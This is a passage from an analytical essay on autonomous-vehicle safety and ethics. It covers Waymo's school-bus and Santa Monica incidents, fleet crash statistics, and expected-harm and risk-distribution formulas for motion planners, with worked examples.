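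Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its vehicles are programmed to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the vehicle drove on to clear the way. The rule about priority vehicles had existed before the release without causing this behaviour.

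In these encounters the vehicle had usually detected enough to begin stopping. The new prediction method was an engineering failure, but it could cause a violation only because the software ranked the duty to keep out of a bus's way above the duty to stay still while children might be crossing. Probably nobody at Waymo believed that a bus's progress mattered more than a child's safety, and the ranking emerged from two rules that each looked harmless. The remedy removed that ranking. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

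The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine. Senator Markey's office cited one of the Austin cases, in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo the wrong answer. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January, and it sent the remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

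The agent made the immediate error, but an earlier setting made it dangerous. One wrong answer was apparently enough to move a vehicle that had already stopped correctly. Waiting would have done very little harm because the car was empty, while driving on could have killed a child, so the vehicle should have required much stronger evidence to drive on than to remain stopped.

Austin's school district had proposed a simpler precaution, which was for Waymo to keep its vehicles away during the hours when pupils board and leave buses. The district told CBS News that the company refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). People at Waymo, rather than its software, made this choice. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.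 Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

### A child in Santa Monica, 2026

In the hardest of the four cases to judge, the software may have done everything right. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five cars waiting in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her, and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

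According to Waymo's statement, the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. The company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the impact would have had more than five times the energy with a human driver, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed.

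But this comparison seems to take the approach speed as given. It concerns how well the vehicle reacted, while NHTSA's question is about how it was driving beforehand. The agency's opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), asks whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby.

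The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so the vehicle was well within it. However, a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. For a given braking distance, the square of the initial speed minus the square of the final speed stays the same. A vehicle that slows from 17 to 6 mph could therefore have stopped completely in the same distance from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

If the Waymo had kept to 15 mph, it would probably have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming it braked equally hard and she appeared at the same distance. The lower speed would have added less than two seconds per 100 metres, and the car had no passengers to delay.

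The vehicle was not necessarily driving badly. The speed that would have prevented a collision looks obvious afterwards, and a driver going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone would normally be considered careful. No public evidence so far points to a failure of perception or engineering. If there was a failure, it was in how strongly Waymo had set the vehicle to slow down for children it could not yet see.

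Outsiders can't easily check that setting. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how it determines their speed limits and how its vehicles detect children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. NHTSA's inquiry has no reported outcome, and Claims Journal mentioned it without one as recently as 9 November 2026. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

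Unlike in the Cruise case, the Waymo stayed in its lane after the collision, and a remote agent called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb.

### Injuries across the fleet

Four cases can't show whether automated vehicles are dangerous overall. The newest comparison is Waymo's own and covers 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its vehicles had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. This implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo also calculates that its vehicles had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 95 per cent.

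Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports and estimates of the distance people drive in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company then applies a 32 per cent correction to the injury crashes, because people don't report every minor collision, whereas Waymo must report its own. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. An error in the correction would change the result, though it would have to be enormous to remove an 82 per cent difference.

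The type of vehicle could also explain part of the gap. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with human-driven cars that include old ones, so the figures may mainly reflect the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of insurance claims that tested a similar explanation. It found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore accounts for little of the difference in claims.

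In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American motor insurers, published an independent check that compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas and years. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 reports about automated vehicles met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Counting only those crashes, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries.

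The IIHS result agrees well with Waymo's, but it covers a smaller, earlier sample, from 2021 to 2024, and relies on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. We can also infer little from Waymo's success about a competitor with different sensors and software.

Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four over the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. With so few expected, chance could easily hide a real difference or make one appear where none exists. The human rate is also a national figure that includes fast rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city driving.

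### Who bears the remaining risk

Two automated fleets can reduce total injuries by the same amount but distribute the remaining injuries very differently. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot or on bicycles. A fleet that injures 12 people in cars and 8 outside them cuts the total by 80 per cent, and so does a fleet that injures 2 in cars and 18 outside. Either fleet makes both groups safer than before, but with the second, pedestrians and cyclists suffer nine-tenths of the injuries, possibly because the vehicles protect their passengers at other people's expense.

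Waymo's published breakdown shows no sign of this. Clubic reports reductions in injury crashes of 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists. For pedestrians, that means 86 fewer crashes, about 6 instead of the 92 expected with human drivers. Pedestrian crashes therefore made up between 3 and 4 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 9 per cent for human drivers.

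These categories are still broad. A nine-year-old outside her school and an adult at a traffic light both count as pedestrians, so vehicles could become much safer for pedestrians in general while improving little for children who run out between parked cars. Results also vary by city. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

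Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers can show that people are safer with the fleet than without it, but not whether the same vehicles with different settings would treat people more fairly. For the girl in Santa Monica, the useful comparison may be between a Waymo at 17 mph and a Waymo at 15. To make such comparisons across a fleet, researchers would need to know the vehicles' settings as well as their crashes, and companies publish very little about the settings.

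### The argument from overall benefit

A defender of the industry could accept all of this and reply that it hardly matters. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads every year. If automated vehicles could prevent most of these deaths, a long debate about passing distances might lead to more deaths than a better passing distance would prevent. Kalra and Groves (2017), of the research organisation RAND, quantified this reasoning in *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled many possible futures and found that releasing automated vehicles when they are slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

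This is a persuasive argument against delay if the safety figures hold for the vehicles in question. It would be wrong to keep a fleet with Waymo's injury record off the road until philosophers agreed about the tunnel problem. But the fleet's benefit does not justify every choice its makers have built into it. A hospital that halves its death rate still should not neglect the patients in one ward, even if they too are better off than before.

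Correcting a setting also need not delay the use of robotaxis. Waymo distributed its first school-bus fix in less than two weeks. The fix evidently did not solve the whole problem, but it can be improved without giving up robotaxis. Neglecting such settings can deprive society of their benefits. After the San Francisco crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not properly disclosed the dragging to regulators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

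If automated vehicles drove so cautiously that passengers went back to their own cars, the extra care could cause more injuries than it prevented. Anyone choosing the vehicles' settings would have to take this into account. How much it counts against driving at 15 mph past a school depends on how many passengers would leave over a delay of a few seconds.

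## Weighing consequences by expected harm

Slowing down past a school will certainly delay the passengers by a few seconds, while driving on at normal speed carries a small chance of injuring a child. To compare a certain delay with a possible injury, engineers multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. The total is the expected harm, or risk. A vehicle that always takes the path with the lowest total applies consequentialism very literally, because only a path's possible consequences count.

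### The formula

For each possible path, the planner estimates what could happen and how likely each outcome is. It gives every outcome a severity score, multiplies the score by the probability and adds up the products for that path. The vehicle takes the path with the lowest total.

Goodall writes the total for a single path as

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

Here X is the set of outcomes a path could lead to, and x is one of them. P(x|X) is the probability of that outcome if the vehicle takes the path, s(x) is its severity, and Σ means the planner adds up the results for all outcomes. Goodall calls this a primitive form of what a vehicle would need. He thinks finding the outcomes and their probabilities is the hardest part technically, and the severity function s is the hardest part morally.

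The two parts overlap a little. Someone has to decide which outcomes to list, and if frightening a cyclist isn't listed, her fright has no weight in the calculation. The severity function also depends on facts, such as how often an impact at 40 km/h breaks bones.

Calculating expected harm requires a numerical score for each harm, not just a ranking. Goodall suggests starting from rules that most people accept, for example that injury is preferable to death and property damage to injury. With these rules, a vehicle can choose between a certain injury and a certain death, but not between a certain injury and a 1 in 50 chance of death. If an injury scores 1 and a death 100, the 1 in 50 chance of death has an expected harm of 2, so the vehicle should accept the injury. If a death scores only 20, the expected harm is 0.4, so the vehicle should risk the death instead.

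Developers can derive weights for different harms from people's judgements. Goodall describes a model funded by the US Army, the Metric of Evil, which adds up the evil of each consequence of a battlefield action. A panel of experts rated a set of test cases, and the model's developers adjusted its weights until its ratings matched the panel's. The resulting weights are usable but only as good as the panel's judgement, and the model gives its user no evidence for its conclusions.

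### The bus on the bridge

Goodall adapts an example from the writer Gary Marcus. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but avoids the bus. It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus steers back in time, and the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If the attempt fails, the two vehicles collide at their corners, which is more dangerous than a full frontal crash.

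Goodall gives no figures for this example, so the ones below are invented.

| Path | Harm to people in the car | Harm to people in the bus | Probability of the crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Squeeze past | 7 | 5 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

The car hits the bus because that path has the lowest expected harm, at 8. If the planner put the chance of failing to squeeze past at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the expected harm of squeezing past would fall to 7.2 and the car would try it. The choice changes at a probability of two-thirds, where the 12 points of harm from a failed attempt give an expected harm of 8, the same as hitting the bus. An error of about 13 percentage points in one estimate is therefore enough to change the car's choice.

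A change of values can have just as large an effect. If the probability stays at 0.8 but harm to people in the bus counts double, hitting the bus scores 11 and squeezing past it scores 13.6. Driving off the bridge still scores 10, now the lowest of the three, so the car drives off the bridge. The sensors and predictions are the same as in the first case, so an investigator who examined only those could not explain why one car hit the bus and the other went over the edge.

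### From impact speed to injury

The factual part of the severity function starts from crash records. Researchers note how fast each vehicle was going and how badly people were hurt, then fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) quotes a widely used curve for pedestrians, which comes from German records of 2,127 people in accidents between 1999 and 2007:

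P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

P is the probability that the pedestrian dies and v is the impact speed in km/h. The curve gives 1.5 per cent at 30 km/h, 8 per cent at 50 and 35 per cent at 70. The pedestrian who stepped out 10 metres in front of a vehicle doing 50 km/h was hit at 35 km/h, which carries a 2.3 per cent chance of death. Without the vehicle's 0.2-second delay before braking, the impact would have been at 26 km/h and the chance about 1 per cent, so the delay more than doubled her risk of dying.

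When two vehicles collide, their masses matter too. Researchers therefore use the change in speed that each vehicle undergoes in the crash, written Δv. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes it as the best available measure of severity for anyone without sophisticated crash-test equipment. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate it for road user A in a collision with B as

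Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction gives A's share of the change. Suppose a car of 1.5 tonnes meets a lorry of 15 tonnes head-on, with both travelling at 50 km/h. The car's speed changes by 91 km/h and the lorry's by only 9. The planner therefore needs a separate severity for each person in the collision, not one for the collision as a whole.

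Geisslinger and colleagues then convert Δv into an estimated harm H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

c₀ and c₁ come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. There are separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. H is based on the probability of an injury at level 3 or above on a medical scale that runs from minor to life-threatening. At each moment along a path, the planner multiplies H by the probability of a collision, and it uses the highest product as that person's risk. It does not add the products together, because the collision probabilities at different moments are not independent. If the vehicle is close to a cyclist for two seconds, the chance of hitting her at the end depends on whether it has already hit her.

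The paper gives no error figure for this harm model. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner produced much lower estimated risks for pedestrians and cyclists than a planner that considered only its own vehicle's risk. Yet in the simulated crashes, the two planners did pedestrians and cyclists similar amounts of harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to unavoidable inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes. The harm in those crashes was also calculated, so the test cannot show how well H predicts real injuries.

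Mueller (2025), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), fitted new injury-risk curves to 202 American pedestrian crashes. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, pedestrians in the United States begin to suffer more serious injuries at lower speeds than European curves indicate, and tall front ends magnify the effect of speed. A robotaxi in Los Angeles that relied on a European curve would probably underestimate the danger to pedestrians.

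A sample of this size also has random error. Suppose 50 of the 202 crashes happened near the speed at which half the pedestrians suffer a serious injury. The true share at that speed could plausibly be anything from roughly 36 to 64 per cent. Fitting one curve to all the crashes narrows this range, but only if the curve has the right shape.

A good statistical fit can hide the other kinds of error. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits curves to German crashes and finds that the risk of severe or fatal injury is higher for cyclists than for people in cars and rises more steeply with speed. It treats the model's near-zero standard deviation as a sign of a good fit. The model may fit the German crashes well, but that doesn't establish whether the curves apply to taller cars or another country.

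Crash databases also tend to contain a disproportionate share of severe crashes, because investigators are less likely to record minor ones. This makes any given speed look more dangerous than it is. *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, a study on Waymo's website of 2,499 collisions between cars and motorcycles, examines the effect of reweighting such data to match national statistics. It also finds that age significantly affects injury risk. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and sex, in line with ethics committees' recommendations, though this makes their estimates less accurate for individuals.

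### From injury to a score

Even with perfect injury curves, a designer would still have to turn the probabilities into severity scores, and some methods contain surprising value judgements. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for testing the perception systems of automated vehicles, scores the severity of a collision from 0 to 1. An even chance of death scores 0.8 and certain death scores 1. Serious injuries score from 0.2 to 0.8, and moderate ones below 0.2.

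This severity function may work well enough for grading perception errors, but it would be a strange choice for a planner. Certain death would score only a quarter more than a 50 per cent chance of death, although its expected harm is twice as great. Raising someone's chance of dying from 50 to 100 per cent would add 0.2 points, as much as causing, with certainty, a moderate injury to someone who would otherwise be unharmed.

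A designer could use physical energy instead, which looks more objective. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, base severity on the speeds of the two road users and on the quantity

m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses. They multiply the result by a weight that depends on which parts collide. In their examples they give the greatest weight to collisions in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, then to frontal collisions and finally to rear ones.

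The method was demonstrated on collisions between vehicles. If a designer applied it to cyclists without changing the weights, it would badly underestimate the harm to them. The mass term is 750 kg for two 1,500 kg cars, but about 85 kg for one of those cars and a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. At the same speeds, hitting the cyclist would score about a ninth as much as hitting the other car, although she is far more likely to die. The designer has to correct this by increasing the weight given to harm to the cyclist, and physics does not determine how large that weight should be.

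The way a planner combines several people's injuries also matters. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the injury risks in two colliding vehicles into the probability that at least one injury occurs. If each driver has an even chance of injury, that probability is 75 per cent, while the expected number of injured drivers is one. Regulators might reasonably use the probability to limit how often injury crashes happen. But a planner that used it would treat a crash certain to injure two people as no worse than a crash certain to injure one.

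### Robots that simulate before they move

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), researchers in Bristol, built a simple version of this kind of choice with small wheeled robots and an imaginary hole. They gave one robot an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings so that it could test the consequences of an action before carrying it out. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and the hole was 60 centimetres square. A second robot, standing in for a human, could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, and the researchers pointed it straight at the edge.

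A laptop ran the robot's simulation twice a second. Each run had enough computing power to simulate about 300 seconds of movement, which the researchers divided into 10-second forecasts for some 30 possible actions. They explain the scoring with a simpler case of four actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
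|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. In the table, that action is moving ahead and to the right, so that the robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole.

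Minimising total harm gives the same answer here, because 4 plus 4 is the lowest sum. But if the collision scored 6 each for the human and the robot, the total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let the human fall, for a total of 10. Winfield and colleagues' rule would still make the robot intervene, because it puts the human ahead of the robot. Their method also differs from Goodall's formula in that it uses no probabilities. The simulation makes a single forecast, in which the other robot continues in a straight line at its present speed.

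For the experiments, the researchers replaced the hand-written scores with a function that gave higher scores to positions near the robot's destination. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, a stronger function gave higher scores to positions near that robot. When alone in the arena, the robot avoided the hole in every run. In every run with one endangered robot, it left its route and got in the other robot's way, which triggered that robot's obstacle avoidance and turned it aside. The straight-line forecast was slightly inaccurate, but the simulation restarted every half-second from the latest positions, so the errors shrank as the robots approached each other.

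The researchers then added a second endangered robot, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports on 33 runs. The robot saved one of the others in 16 runs and both in 3. In the remaining 14 it saved neither, although it had time to save one. Videos showed that it sometimes dithered, in Winfield's term, by starting towards one robot, turning almost immediately towards the other, and losing the time it needed to reach either.

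These 14 failures come from repeating the calculation every half-second without taking account of the choice already under way. They do not come from the wrong values, because no plausible severity function would rank saving neither robot above saving one. The successful runs depended partly on luck, because small differences in starting times and positions made one robot's danger register first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it.

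That seems right for a rule about who deserves rescue. A rule that the robot should finish the rescue it has started would be much less controversial, and it would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs. An automated vehicle needs a similar rule, because its planner also recalculates many times a second. If swerving left and swerving right have almost equal scores, small changes in the sensor data could make the vehicle alternate between them until it is too late to do either. Designers can prevent this by adding a small penalty for changing plan, as long as the penalty is not so high that the vehicle ignores new information.

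### Wrong probabilities

The laboratory robot's task was easier in one respect, because a system of cameras gave it the exact position of everything that mattered. On a road, the planner must estimate positions, movements and intentions, and any error affects the expected harm it calculates. Geisslinger and colleagues include only the uncertainty about where other road users will go, leaving out errors in detecting and locating them and in controlling the vehicle. Their planner's probabilities therefore look more certain than they are.

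Goodall says that a planner should also consider how confident it is in its estimates, but his formula has no term for this. A 1 per cent risk calculated in clear daylight and a 1 per cent risk guessed in fog produce the same score. One remedy is to use a range of probabilities. If the chance of failing to squeeze past the bus is between 0.6 and 0.9, that path scores between 7.2 and 10.8, while hitting the bus scores 8. Hitting the bus is then at most 0.8 points worse than trying to squeeze past, but could be as much as 2.8 points better. A cautious designer might therefore prefer the head-on crash even without knowing which path has the lower expected harm, though how cautious to be is a further value judgement.

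Some of the probabilities are based on hardly any data. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the risk of a collision can look very different to the people involved. When an automated vehicle overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, it may calculate little danger, but the other driver has had no chance to predict the manoeuvre. They therefore make the vehicle estimate how predictable its path is to others.

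Methods for estimating this uncertainty are still at an early stage, so the researchers set it by hand to low, moderate or high. In one simulated merge, the vehicle's choice depended on this unmeasured value. It accelerated into a narrow gap between two cars at the low setting, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back at the other two.

### Uncertain classification

In principle, expected harm works well when a planner cannot reliably identify what is in front of the vehicle, as is often the case. Suppose a shape lying in the road has a 95 per cent chance of being a plastic sheet and a 5 per cent chance of being a person. Suppose also, with invented scores again, that hitting a person counts as 100, hitting the sheet counts as 0, and braking hard has an expected harm of 1 because the car behind might hit the vehicle. Driving on has an expected harm of 5, so the vehicle brakes. Software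 that used only the most likely label would treat the shape as a sheet, score driving on as 0, and hit a person in one such case in twenty.

Weighing consequences by expected harm works only if the software considers the right possibilities and estimates their probabilities accurately. Uber's software in Tempe did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This in effect gave that possibility a probability of zero, so its expected harm was also zero, even though the pedestrian could be killed. A wrong label can also distort the severity, for instance if the planner mistakes a cyclist for a car and applies the injury curve for vehicle occupants.

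### Limited computing time

Goodall's formula adds a list of separate outcomes, but a real collision can happen at any combination of positions, angles and speeds. The sum then becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. A common way to estimate it is to draw random samples of where everyone might be and count the collisions. If the chance of a collision on some path is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples will contain one collision on average and often none. The planner would need about a million samples to reduce the typical error to 10 per cent for that path alone, and it has many paths to compare.

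In their paper on risk estimation, Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with a few overlapping circles, which makes collisions quicker to calculate. The circles stick out slightly beyond the vehicle, so the method overestimates the chance of a collision. This error is sensible when the planner only has to check that a gap is safe, but more harmful when it compares danger to a cyclist with danger to a lorry driver. Overestimating the danger to one makes the planner more likely to steer towards the other.

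A simpler limit for Winfield's robot was simulation time. Its 300 seconds of simulation allowed it to test 30 actions with a 10-second forecast for each, and doubling the length of the forecast would have halved the number of actions. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 10 metres away has 0.72 seconds, enough to finish a half-second simulation only once. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand which paths the planner should examine, and it can't choose a path it never examines, even if that path would have hurt nobody.

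### Harms with no common unit

The formula requires a single scale for a dented door, a broken leg and a death. Insurers already put a price on all three, but Goodall shows that using money as the scale leads to unfair results, such as a vehicle that steers towards a motorcyclist because his helmet would reduce the cost of his injuries. He suggests starting instead from the values placed on life in medicine, for example in choosing who receives an organ transplant. Jeremy, an early program that he describes, multiplied the intensity of an outcome's utility by its duration and its probability. It could therefore compare a short, severe pain with a long, mild one, but the user had to supply all three numbers.

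Geisslinger and colleagues leave out property damage because they think personal injury clearly takes priority, and they decline to judge whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. In practice, though, their planner treats the two as equal, because H is based on the probability of a serious injury or worse. Two crashes with the same probability get the same score, even if most of the victims would recover from one and die in the other.

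A planner must also compare harm with things that are not injuries. As long as an acceptably safe path exists, the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues describe adds a penalty for risk to penalties for discomfort and lost progress, and chooses the path with the lowest total. It therefore needs a setting for how much a passenger's time counts against a cyclist's safety. If lost progress carries very little weight, the vehicle may follow the cyclist for kilometres, and if it carries a great deal, the vehicle will squeeze past her.

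Even if people agreed on every score, the total would not show how the harm is divided. Hitting the bus on the bridge scored 8 because the people in the car suffered 5 points of harm and those in the bus 3. It would also have scored 8 if the bus passengers had suffered all of it.

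## Dividing risk among the people on the road

A vehicle that minimises total harm takes no account of who suffers it, so it can choose its victims for reasons most people would reject. Counting injuries instead of money does not prevent this. If the vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, and the expected harm is 4 for the rider with a helmet and 6 for the rider without, it will hit the one with the helmet. Goodall observes that a vehicle choosing between two cars would likewise hit the one with the higher safety rating. This would maximise overall safety, but he thinks most people would consider it unfair.

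Better estimates would not remove the unfairness, because helmets and strong car bodies do reduce harm. Riders who protect themselves would be hit more often, to the benefit of riders who don't. If this became widely known, people would also have less reason to buy a helmet. Yet the planner can't simply ignore how well protected people are, because it would then treat hitting a cyclist as no worse than hitting a lorry at the same speed.

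### Small shifts across a fleet

Every vehicle has to choose a position in its lane, though few will ever face a choice between two motorcyclists. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan pointed out in 2019 that small shifts in lane position, repeated across a fleet, change who gets injured. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) illustrates the choice of position with the familiar case of a vehicle driving between a lorry and a cyclist.

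Suppose a company runs 100,000 vehicles and each passes ten cyclists a day, or 365 million passes a year in total. Its engineers program the vehicles to drive slightly further from lorries and closer to cyclists. On each pass, this raises the cyclist's chance of a serious injury by 1 in 10 million and lowers the passengers' chance by 1.2 in 10 million. Over a year, about 37 more cyclists and 44 fewer passengers are seriously injured. The total number of serious injuries falls by about 7, so a planner that minimises the total would make the change. No cyclist could detect the change by watching a single vehicle.

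There is a good argument for making the change anyway. Someone who spends as much time riding in these vehicles as cycling beside them would be safer overall, and if everybody divided their time this way, the lowest total would be in everybody's interest. But people divide their time differently, and a child who cycles to school and never takes a robotaxi bears the extra risk without the benefit. Goodall reports a similar argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin, that a fall in total deaths might be unacceptable if more cyclists died.

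Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour passengers. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that automated vehicles should minimise overall risk but preferred vehicles that put their own occupants first. He warns that if vehicles favour their occupants, collisions with lorries could decline faster than other collisions.

### Three paths and three rules

Suppose a vehicle carrying one passenger can overtake a cyclist on any of three paths while another car approaches. The table lists invented values for the expected harm to each person.

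| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Other driver | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 5.5 |

A vehicle that minimises total risk takes path A, which leaves the cyclist with seven times the risk of anyone else. A vehicle that minimises the risk to the worst-off person takes path B, where nobody's risk exceeds 5. A vehicle that requires strictly equal risk takes path C, although the cyclist, the passenger and the other driver would all be safer on path B. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

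The objection is a particular problem when dividing risk. Geisslinger notes that a sum of money being divided usually stays the same, whereas the total risk can vary from one option to another. A vehicle can therefore make the shares of risk more equal by putting everyone in greater danger.

Protecting the worst-off person has a different weakness. Choosing B over A takes 2 units of risk off the cyclist and adds 4 to the other driver, which some people would accept because the cyclist started with so much more risk. But the rule would also choose B if it gave the cyclist and the driver 6.9 units each, which would add 5.9 units to the driver's risk to spare the cyclist 0.1.

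A designer can avoid both extremes by counting each extra unit of risk more heavily when the person already bears a lot, for example by adding the squares of the individual risks. Paths A and B then score 51 each, and path C scores 90.75. A slightly steeper rule than squaring would choose B, and a slightly gentler one would choose A. None of these rules would choose C over B, because they always give a worse score to a path that is worse for everyone.

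### A planner that combines several principles

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in one planner. Once it has estimated every road user's risk on each path, it calculates a cost for the way the path divides risk:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight that the designer has to choose. The final term, J_R, reduces the weight of risk to people who are responsible for creating it. The other terms are

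J_B = ΣRᵢ / n

J_E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2)

J_M = (highest Hᵢ)^γ

n is the number of road users, Rᵢ is the risk to person i, and Hᵢ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision. J_B is the average risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle. J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, counting each pair once. J_M concerns the worst harm anyone could suffer. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, reduces the influence of this harm because it is usually unlikely.

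In the three-path example, the average risk is 3 on path A, 3.67 on path B and 5.5 on path C. The average difference in risk between two people is 4 on A, 2.67 on B and zero on C. A planner that used only these two terms, weighted equally, would score A at 7, B at 6.33 and C at 5.5. It would choose C, which is worse than B for everyone. It would choose B only if the weight on equality were between 50 and about 69 per cent of the weight on average risk, and A if the weight on equality were lower.

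The third term ignores probability, although it looks like a rule for protecting the worst-off person. Suppose one path carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9, and another a one-in-ten chance of one with a harm of 0.4. The term favours the second path, even though its expected harm is 0.04 and the first path's is less than 0.000001. Changing γ changes the term's weight relative to the other terms, but not which path the term favours.

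Geisslinger's dissertation describes a feature of the prediction model that could make this worse. The model represents other road users' future positions with bell curves that never reach zero, so it gives a tiny probability even to impossible collisions. A term that disregards probability could give such a collision its full weight unless the software filters it out first.

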